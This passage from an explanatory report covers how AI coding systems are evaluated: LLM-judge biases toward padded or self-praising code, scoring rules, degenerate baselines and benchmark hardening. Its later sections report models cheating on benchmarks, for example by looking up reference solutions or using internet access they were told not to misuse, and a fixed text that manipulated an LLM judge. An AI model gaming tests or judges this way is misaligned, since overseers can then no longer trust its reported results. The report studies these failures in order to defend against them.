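| 1 | 1.6× | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 1.7× | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 2.8× | 85.0% | 50.3% |
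| 6 | 4.1× | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 5.4× | 89.3% | 53.4% |

The padding mostly made the judge more likely to accept a program, whether or not it was correct. If half of a system's programs were correct, this judge would accept 58 per cent of all its programs without padding and 71 per cent with eight unused functions added to each, although the number of correct programs would be the same.

Small amounts of padding had less effect. When Moon and colleagues added one unused function, the accuracy of all six judges changed by an average of 3.1 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The unused functions came from correct solutions to other problems, so the judge may have responded to competent-looking code as well as to length.

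Comments had larger effects. A line at the top reading "correct code" raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 37 to 49 per cent, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 17 to 42 per cent. A comment that misdescribed the task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 87 to 60 per cent. Even replacing the variable names with 24 random letters raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 37 to 48 per cent, although a person would find such names harder to read. A system that habitually describes its own code as robust and complete could therefore get higher scores from an LLM judge, even if nobody intended it.

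These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, but a later experiment found similar weaknesses. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave three judges pairs of solutions, one good and one bad, and attached a note to one solution in each pair without changing the code. They studied twelve kinds of bias, including verbosity, for which the note was a long self-justification. Several notes consistently pushed the judges towards the solution the note was meant to favour, which raised accuracy when that solution was good and lowered it sharply when it was bad. The GPT-based judge's accuracy changed most with a note saying that one answer had "rich formatting and engaging trivia", falling from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent on test-writing tasks. The other two judges were small open models, and one gave a verdict in the required format in only about 44 per cent of cases.

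Both experiments had a known right answer, but *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with the choices developers had made while working. The best judges agreed with the developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the kind of task. In programming by chat, the judges tended to prefer longer explanations of code, while the developers tended to prefer shorter ones.

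Not every model favours length. Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of written answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long but no better. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The measure was

length bias = share of pairs where the longer answer wins − share where the shorter one wins.

The preference for longer answers was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a difference of six, so Claude's preference for short answers is uncertain. The answers were ordinary text, not code, but the spread suggests that evaluators should measure each judge's bias instead of assuming it. For the expense tracker, this means showing the judge a working version and the same version with 600 unused lines added. If the judge prefers the padded one, its verdicts on other long programs are suspect.

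### Corrections for a biased judge

**Swapping the order.** Many judges favour an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and keep only verdicts that agree. Soumik found almost no such bias in the five judges, but measured it with identical answers. Mittal and colleagues found a good deal of it in code, where the answers differ but the better one may be hard to identify. In programming by chat, GPT-5 agreed with developers in 62 per cent of the cases where swapping left its choice unchanged, but in only 52 per cent of cases overall. Swapping does not correct any bias towards longer programs, because a padded program is the same length in either position.

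**Rubrics and reasoning.** A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge scores. Soumik found five combinations of judge and method that significantly increased agreement with people's choices, and none of them used a rubric alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 7.3 percentage points, and combining this with a rubric and swapped order improved it by 11.5. The highest agreement for any judge was 71 per cent.

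Moon and colleagues told Gemini to write test cases first, then judge the code against them. This halved the average effect of the superficial changes for wrong programs, from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but reduced it only slightly for correct ones, from 5.2 to 4.2. Gemini's accuracy on unchanged code also fell, from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent.

Dubois and colleagues, cited by Soumik, introduced length control, a statistical correction that estimates how often a system would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. The correction suits written answers better than programs. One tracker may be longer than another because it can restore a damaged file, and the correction would remove some of the credit it deserves for that.

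In all of these experiments the judge only read text. With a computer, it could start the tracker, add an expense and check the total. This should help with claims such as "correct code", because the judge could see when the code is wrong, but none of the experiments measured how much it helps. The judge would still have to assess maintainability by reading, so padding could still influence it. Removing comments and unreachable functions beforehand would reduce that risk, but would also prevent the judge from assessing the comments or noticing the padding. A separate judgement of the original code can cover both.

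### When people have to fix or accept the code

Hong and colleagues' comparison used an early measure of human effort called human revision cost. It counts how many times someone had to correct a program by hand, for example to fix a wrong class name or a failed import. Each correction typically involved up to three lines. MetaGPT averaged 0.83 corrections per program and ChatDev averaged 2.5, or about 6 and 17 in total over the seven programs.

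This measure can miss a stub such as `monthly_total`, which returns zero without an error, so nobody has an obvious reason to correct it. The count also treats one-minute and one-hour corrections alike, and it does not measure whether anyone would want to keep the code.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked that question of maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The main analysis covers patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR had already removed leftover debugging files, and the maintainers did not require the patches to include tests.

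The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent becomes 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

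The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. The 95 per cent interval around 68 per cent runs from about 55 to 81 per cent, so an acceptance rate of 34 per cent could be adjusted to between 42 and 62 per cent. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. Without any adjustment, the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate differed by 35 percentage points.

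Besides objecting to style, the maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests because the patches left the fault in place or broke something else. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and later models may do better.

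Decisions to accept or reject code in real projects are easier to collect, but they depend on more than the quality of the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined changes submitted by coding agents and evaluated by people. Only 35.7 per cent of the rejections were clear failures by the agent, while 31.2 per cent were related to the project's workflow and 33.1 per cent had no visible reason. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code analyser on 1,210 accepted bug fixes by agents and concluded that acceptance does not reliably reflect code quality.

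### FrontierCode

FrontierCode tries to make maintainers' standards repeatable. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode*, maintainers of well-known open-source projects write the tasks and the grading criteria in advance, so nobody has to review each new patch by hand. A patch goes through several kinds of checks:

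- Tests check its behaviour. For open-ended tasks, a language model may adapt them to the names the agent chose.
- The project's own tools check that the code builds and follows its formatting rules.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, since a test that passes before the repair cannot have detected the fault.
- Limits on scope specify which files the patch may change and by how many lines.
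- An LLM judge reads the patch and answers questions about its design and readability.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning that a failure would prevent acceptance, and gives the criteria weights. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise,

score = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria.

The limits on scope penalise padding directly, which few other benchmarks do. The LLM judge may still have the biases described above, but a narrow question about one design choice is less open to them than a request for an overall grade.

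Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, takes its tasks from 55 per cent more projects than version 1.1 and has 43 per cent more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89 per cent more lines.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
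| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 per cent for Fable 5.2. These figures are average scores, not percentages of patches that were acceptable. Since no patch can score more than 100 per cent, at least 45.5 per cent of Opus 5.5's patches must have cleared every blocker.

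One task in the first version shows how hard it can be to separate quality from taste. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old error stream for the rest. The user sees the same text, but the patch fails a blocker and scores zero because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line of each of these warnings. That is a weakness in the design, but another maintainer might have accepted the patch and fixed the remaining lines later.

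Version 2.0 also has more criteria for thoroughness, which cover requirements that the request omits but an agent could infer. If the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified counted tests as flawed when they covered bugs that the description had left out. The two positions are compatible only if the agent can find the second bug by reading the code, and reasonable reviewers will disagree about which bugs an agent should be able to find that way. An agent that searches for more bugs also risks changing more than the user wanted.

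Cognition makes the FrontierCode benchmark and sells SWE-2, one of the models the benchmark ranks. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that SWE-2 had come within one percentage point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at a much lower cost. Six weeks later, FrontierCode 2.0 put SWE-2 well behind Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, both of which it had beaten before.

The table suggests that this drop did not happen because Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old benchmark. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 percentage points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. If the training had helped only with the old tasks, the lead should have shrunk. Cognition also published the unfavourable result itself.

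Outsiders can check little of this because Cognition keeps the tasks private, for the good reason that models could otherwise learn them. Readers therefore have to trust the company's account of its own accuracy, which is not entirely consistent. Lu and colleagues claim an 81 per cent improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer errors of both kinds. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page. An independent group could inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and have maintainers who did not write the criteria review a sample of the graded patches.

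FrontierCode also concerns changes to existing projects, which have conventions and maintainers who enforce them. A new expense tracker has neither, so its user would have to state what matters in the request, or the evaluator would have to ask several programmers whether they would be willing to take over the program.

### Disagreement and cost

Asking several people shows how much a verdict depends on who gives it. In Mittal and colleagues' study, the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original developer in 83 per cent of code completions but only 67 per cent of requested edits. The sample was small, at 30 cases for each kind of task, but it suggests that even a perfect judge could not match every developer's choice. LLM judges also disagree. In the audit of fast GPU kernels, 42 of the 48 suspicious kernels were flagged by only one of the two models. Benchmark developers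 should therefore publish how often their judges agreed, and treat two systems as tied when the difference between them is smaller than the usual disagreement between judges.

Human judgement also takes a lot of time. The maintainers who built the first FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in all. Once the criteria exist, grading another model takes little time by comparison, whereas METR's method needs new reviews for every patch. AI-generated code may also take longer to review than other code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code.

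*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes reviewers' time as a shared resource that people who submit generated code can easily exhaust. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Even accurate work can burden reviewers if it is padded. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, reported in October 2026 that AI-assisted security reports were now mostly correct but often repetitive and hundreds of lines long.

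Baltes and colleagues suggest using AI for tasks whose results a reviewer can check quickly, with each result linked to its evidence. An LLM judging expense trackers could therefore list files that may be unnecessary instead of giving a grade out of ten. If the list includes the currency-conversion module, a person can delete it, run the tests and use the tracker for a minute to see whether anything is missing.

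## Combining the checks and testing the benchmark itself

An evaluator must combine each program's test results, padding measures, timings and judges' verdicts to produce a ranking. A careless formula can make the ranking wrong even when the measurements are accurate, for example by letting a large file count make up for failed tests. The scoring rule therefore needs its own test, and an easy one is to score programs that should rank low and check that they do.

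### The order of work

The first step is to write requirements that someone can check from outside the program. For example, a test can check that an expense of 12.50 is still in the list after the user closes and reopens an expense tracker, whereas "stores expenses reliably" is too vague to test.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is built entirely on this principle. It gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and asks it to write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. Hidden tests check only outward behaviour, such as what the program prints, so the agent can use any language and any file structure. The agent can also run the original to find out what behaviour a test requires. A request for a new program, such as an expense tracker, comes with no original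 to run, so it has to mention every behaviour the tests will check.

Before any results arrive, the evaluator must then decide which tests count, how many runs each system gets, what score a missing program receives, and how small a difference counts as a tie. Otherwise, the evaluator could choose the measure that favours a preferred system.

Developers can also choose which scores to publish after seeing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could test several private versions on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI systems, and withdraw the scores they didn't want. One company tested 27 versions. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed random error, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high.

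Correctness comes next, as a gate. The benchmark compares padding, speed and cost only among programs that pass, which avoids timing stubs or paying a judge to read them.

File and line counts should be reported separately and have no effect on the ranking. Among 207 solutions that passed at least 75 per cent of their tests, Yang and colleagues found a median of 3 files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines for the originals. Rewarding size would have lowered these solutions' scores, and rewarding brevity would have raised them. Neither is clearly right, because a program packed into three files may be hard to extend, and some of the missing lines may belong to features that failed the tests.

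### Four trackers and one scorecard

Suppose four systems each return an expense tracker, and the evaluator has 20 hidden tests. Program B is a copy of Program A with 30 unused files added. Program C consists of unlabeled stubs that return constants. Program D opens an empty window.

| | Files | Lines | Placeholder text | Starts | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 400 | No | Yes | 15 |
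| B | 36 | 2,000 | No | Yes | 15 |
| C | 40 | 2,400 | No | Yes | 1 |
| D | 1 | 10 | No | Yes | 0 |

Eight of the 20 tests form the gate, two each for entering, listing, totalling and saving expenses. A and B pass all eight, and their five failures concern unusual input such as a damaged data file. The ranking depends on the rule:

| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Number of files | C, B, A, D |
| Number of lines | C, B, A, D |
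| No placeholder text, and starts | Four-way tie |
| Gate, then tests passed, then least padding | A, B (C and D fail the gate) |

Counting files or lines ranks the stubs first and A, the only compact working tracker, third. The rule with the gate ranks A ahead of B because both pass the same tests but B has 1,600 lines that do nothing. The evaluator should compare the number of padding lines rather than a ratio, because adding padding can lower a ratio.

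Many comparisons average their measures into one number. Here each measure runs from 0 to 1, and size is the line count divided by the largest line count, 2,400.

| | Size | No placeholder | Starts | Tests | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| C | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.050 |
| D | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.000 |

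An average lets a high value on one measure offset a low value on another. C fails 19 of 20 tests and still beats A, and the empty window gets half marks. Raising the weight of the tests from 25 to 29 per cent and dividing the rest equally among the other measures puts A ahead of C, but B stays ahead of A as long as size has any weight.

**Products.** Multiplying is stricter, because a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. D gets nothing and C gets very little. A product still cannot repair a bad ingredient, though, and B scores five times as much as A because it is five times as long. (ChatDev's quality score is a product in which no factor tests a feature.)

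The evaluator could replace size with the share of lines that do something. A would then score 0.75 and B would score 0.75 × 400 / 2,000 = 0.15, which ranks them correctly. But an unpadded tracker that passes only 5 tests would score 0.25 and beat B, even though B passes 15 and most users would prefer it.

**Gates.** A gate prevents this kind of exchange, but a single failed test can exclude a program. A tracker that passes 19 tests but fails one of the eight in the gate is excluded, while A, which passes only 15, is not. Excluding the tracker is reasonable if the failed test shows that it loses data, but too harsh if the test concerns the order of the list. A gate should therefore contain only tests that a program must pass to be of any use to the person who asked for it.

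If a program must pass every check to count, readers may learn very little from the score. Yang and colleagues count a task as resolved only if the program passes every test, and the median task has 770 tests. None of the nine models they tested resolved a task. They therefore also report how often a program passed at least 95 per cent of its tests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, did so on 3.0 per cent of tasks, and six models never did. They also publish the share of tests passed, but consider it useful only for comparing models, because a single failed test can mean that the program has a fundamental fault.

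Using padding only to break ties also has a drawback. A tracker with 16 passes and 20,000 lines would outrank A, although one extra test hardly makes up for 19,600 extra lines. Printing test results and padding in adjacent columns is better because readers can weigh such cases themselves.

The share of tests passed also depends on what the test writer tested most. If 10 of the 20 tests check the list in slightly different ways, a tracker that only lists expenses passes half of them. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks in the same format, uses up to 15 separate runs by AI agents to write the tests for each program. It then removes tests that repeat or contain one another, so that extra runs cover more behaviour instead of giving more credit for the same behaviour.

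### Acceptance tests for a benchmark

The scorecard also works in reverse, as a test of the scoring rule. B, C and D are degenerate baselines, deliberately bad submissions that an evaluator runs through a benchmark to see what they score. The evaluator also needs a reference solution. Suppose a programmer writes one with 5 files and 300 lines that passes all 20 tests. Before anyone ranks a real system, the benchmark should meet four conditions:

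- An empty program scores near zero.
- A repository of stubs scores near zero.
- A padded copy never outscores the original.
- The reference solution scores near the top, ahead of every degenerate baseline.

| Scoring rule | Empty program | Stubs | Padded copy | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Meets | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Lines | Meets | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No placeholder text, and starts | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
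| Average of four measures | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Product of four measures | Meets | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Gate, then tests, then padding | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |

The reference solution scores poorly on several rules because it is short. Its product is 0.125, the same as A's, although it passes five more tests than A.

The padded-copy test needs no new tasks and works on any submission. The evaluator takes a program, adds modules that nothing uses, and sends both versions through the whole process, including any LLM judge. Both versions should get identical test results. A judge's scores vary by chance, so one pair is weak evidence. If padding had no effect and there were no ties, the padded copy would score higher in 16 or more of 20 pairs less than 1 per cent of the time. The padding should vary, because a rule that catches duplicate files may miss files that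 differ.

### What published baselines found

Empty submissions have scored well on well-known benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service work. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The agent should refuse, and the benchmark checks this by confirming that the database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing leaves every database unchanged, so it passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35 per cent. A test that checks only whether a tracker rejects negative amounts has the same fault.

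Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and *outcome validity*, which means that a positive result shows that the agent completed the task. It also sets out reporting requirements, including the scores of trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, six had a reference solution that could solve the tasks automatically, but only one reported a trivial baseline. They found that an agent could score 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs, without solving anything, because the benchmark did not protect the tests from the agent.

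ProgramBench applies the idea to each test, requiring it to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. When an AI agent wrote the tests without further checks, the dummy passed 18.5 per cent of them on average. Automatic rules that flag weak tests, such as those that only check whether the program exits normally, reduced this to 3.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed, so the dummy is guaranteed to score zero. A slightly better stub, such as one that prints the correct help text, could still score some points. Running several stubs of increasing quality would show how many.

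LLM judges need a separate baseline that tests whether an answer can manipulate them. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same answer to every question. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the study's main benchmark, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a reference model. Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. But a fixed text that confused the judge about which parts of its instructions were genuine won 86.5 per cent after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified real model.

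Zheng and colleagues developed the null model's fixed text without using the benchmark's questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have helped. The correction for length raised the null model's win rate by almost ten points, from 76.9 per cent, because the text was short. That judge is now old, and this particular text may not work on a newer one. The test is still worth running, and a software benchmark can run it by giving its judge the same irrelevant program for every request.

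### Agents that attack and repair a benchmark

A fixed set of bad programs reveals only the faults its author thought of, so researchers have used AI agents to look for others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an agent that audits a benchmark by trying to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks. It came close to a perfect score on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Zhu and colleagues had found no weakness of this kind in SWE-bench Verified ten months earlier, so a clean audit is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. The near-perfect scores measure what an agent could get by deliberately exploiting a benchmark, so they do not show that the models on any leaderboard cheated.

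Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, added automatic repair. They first asked three models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work, and found that 323 of the tasks (16 per cent) allowed it. Their repair procedure uses three agents:

1. A hacker tries up to three times to get full marks without doing the task. Unlike an ordinary contestant, it can read the scoring code.
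2. If the hacker succeeds, a fixer changes the scoring code to reject what it did.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes.

The cycle repeats until the hacker fails, up to ten times. Tasks that share scoring code also share the repairs. All three agents ran on a small model, Gemini 3 Flash. For the final evaluation, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked the benchmarks with and without hints from published exploits, and also tried to solve the tasks honestly.

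| | Attacks with hints | Attacks without hints | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| Terminal Bench | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench result looks perfect but depended on a late correction. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the reference solution. The repairs blocked a standard way of submitting GPU code that the reference did not use, so the final version rejected every honest attempt while the reference kept passing. The honest pass rate returned to 98 per cent only after they showed the fixer these failures and had it relax two defences. A benchmark must therefore accept its reference solution, but this does not show that it accepts other honest solutions. A benchmark that rejects everything also has an attack rate of zero, so that figure means little without the honest pass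 rate.

The zeros in the table also leave out any smaller frauds on KernelBench, where an attack counted as successful only if it produced a reported speedup of at least 12x. They don't show whether attacks adapted to the repairs would succeed either, because the attackers wrote their programs once and the evaluation scored those same programs against each version of the benchmark.

Terminal Bench is a better guide to software generation because its 77 tasks differ from one another, as requests for programs do. The repairs more than halved the attacks made without hints but did much less against already published exploits. After the repairs, the benchmark also accepted about one in seven fewer honest attempts. In one task, the repair rejected legitimate programs that used a slightly different formula. Some tasks could not be repaired because honest and dishonest methods produce exactly the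 same result.

Wang and colleagues' audit suggests that repairs are more likely to work when a benchmark already keeps the agent separate from the scoring code. After one round of repairs, almost all the original attacks failed, but a new audit found others, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Those four already had reasonably good separation, and three rounds brought the share below 10 per cent on all of them and to zero on two. Where the agent and the scoring code shared an environment, new attacks got around the repairs, and the designers would have to separate the two before further patches could do much good.

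Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe a similar problem in three repairs at Scale AI. Blocking the route an agent had used to reach a hidden answer sometimes left another route open. They therefore test each repair by repeating the old exploit, confirming that the reference solution still passes, and letting agents attempt the task afresh. They then inspect any new passes by the same standard as before. If no agent passes honestly after a repair, they treat the task as secure but not yet fit for use. Their final repairs met all the conditions, but three cases are too few to establish how often the method succeeds.

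### No leaderboard without an audit trail

All of this work helps readers only if the results reach them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM* and posted in November, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should accompany the score wherever it appears, and should include:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
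- the details that the tests require but the tasks don't mention
- the steps taken to keep tasks and answers out of training data
- the uncertainty that remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

The second score would be useful for SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. If that estimate is right, the model that scored 80.3 per cent could have solved anywhere from about 72 per cent to all of the sound tasks. Readers cannot narrow this range from the published figures because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish a list of the tasks it judged broken.

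Ganhotra wants companies' private benchmarks to meet the same standard. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1 per cent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5 per cent for the previous model. The announcement did not describe how OpenAI had chosen or checked the tasks, and it included no results for other companies' models.

The proposal was written for benchmarks that test changes to existing code. A comparison of whole programs would also need to publish the generated programs, the adapters that connected them to the tests, the logs of every run including failures, and the scores of the four acceptance tests. Most of this already exists when the evaluation ends, so publishing it takes little extra work. Readers could then find the 30 unused files in B by inspecting the program, without relying on someone else's padding measure.

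An audit trail shows only what somebody looked for, and a long one can give false confidence. It also can't make up for a bad metric. If the main score is a line count, complete logs confirm only that the lines exist.

### What a reader can check in a bare results table

Often there is no trail, only a table in a paper or an advertisement. A reader can still do several things with it:

- Cover the columns for files, lines and tokens and rank the systems again. If the winner changes, its lead came from size.
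- Look for a row with an empty program or a human-written reference, which mark the two ends of the scale.
- Check that the percentages are possible. With 50 tasks and one run each, the share of tasks solved must be a multiple of 2 per cent, so 73 per cent means extra runs, missing tasks or a mistake.
- Work out the margin of error. For a share p of n independent tasks it is about 2 × √(p(1 − p) / n). A score of 60 per cent on 50 tasks has a margin of 14 points, so a lead of 4 points is very weak evidence.
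- Find out who wrote the tests, how many attempts each system had, and whether the company that published the table sells one of the systems in it.

Missing information justifies less confidence, but it is not evidence of cheating. Zhu and colleagues found that only one of the ten well-known benchmarks they assessed reported any measure of statistical significance.

Calculations based on benchmark scores cannot show whether a system earned its passes. To find out, Luo and colleagues read the logs of 3,810 successful runs. On 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Claude Fable 5 and the earlier Claude models in the comparison had all passed, they found confirmed cheating by Fable 5 on 36, often by looking up the reference solution. The later Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 49, with confirmed cheating on 4 of those. Fable 5 therefore leads by 49 to 36 on total passes, but Fable 5.1 leads by 32 to 13 if only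 passes without confirmed cheating count.

These tasks were chosen because the older models had passed them, so the totals do not rank the models in general, and the test conditions differed between models. LLM judges gave the verdicts. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand, and the judges matched them on all 31 where the two agreed, but this is weak evidence of how accurate the judges are on harder cases. Even so, the gap is large and reverses the order. OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern on the same benchmark, where GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 68 per cent of the compared tasks and GPT-6 Astra on none.

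### Secret checks and public ones

Others can reproduce a benchmark's results only if its tests are published, but developers can then train on them. Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited by Ganhotra, found that models did much better on public coding problems that resembled their training data than on those that did not. Keeping the tests secret avoids this, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them, as they do with FrontierCode and with companies' internal benchmarks. Secrecy also protects only the questions, so it doesn't stop methods like the null model, which succeeded without seeing any.

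An evaluator can publish the requirements, the scoring code, the degenerate baselines and a sample of the tests without giving away the answers. For the remaining tests, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash in advance, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. When those tests become public a year later, readers can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones the evaluator used. Tests that use random values are safer to publish from the start.

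Preventing access tends to be more reliable than detecting misuse. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A majority of nine LLM judges flagged 20 to 36 per cent of the tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. But the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 per cent of tasks, so the true rate is unclear. The benchmark now runs without an internet connection, which stops a model from looking anything up during the test but not from reproducing code from its training data.

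Every fixed check eventually becomes a target, so Goodhart's law applies to the checks in this section as well as to the original measure. If developers know which eight tests form the gate, they can perfect those eight behaviours and neglect the other twelve. If the benchmark breaks ties in favour of less padding, a system can win by deleting error handling that no test covers, or by squeezing five statements onto one line. AlpacaEval introduced its length correction to stop long answers from winning, but the correction then helped a short fraudulent answer.

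A benchmark needs maintenance. The evaluator can replace some of the hidden tests in each round, rerun the empty, stubbed and padded programs after every change, and number each version so that nobody compares scores across versions. This costs money, and the new tests may accidentally be harder than the old ones. A human-written tracker that nobody tuned to either set of tests helps to show whether a system's score fell because the new tests are harder or because the system had adapted to the old ones. If the system falls from 90 per cent on the old tests to 60 on the new ones while the tracker stays at 95, the system had probably adapted to the old tests.
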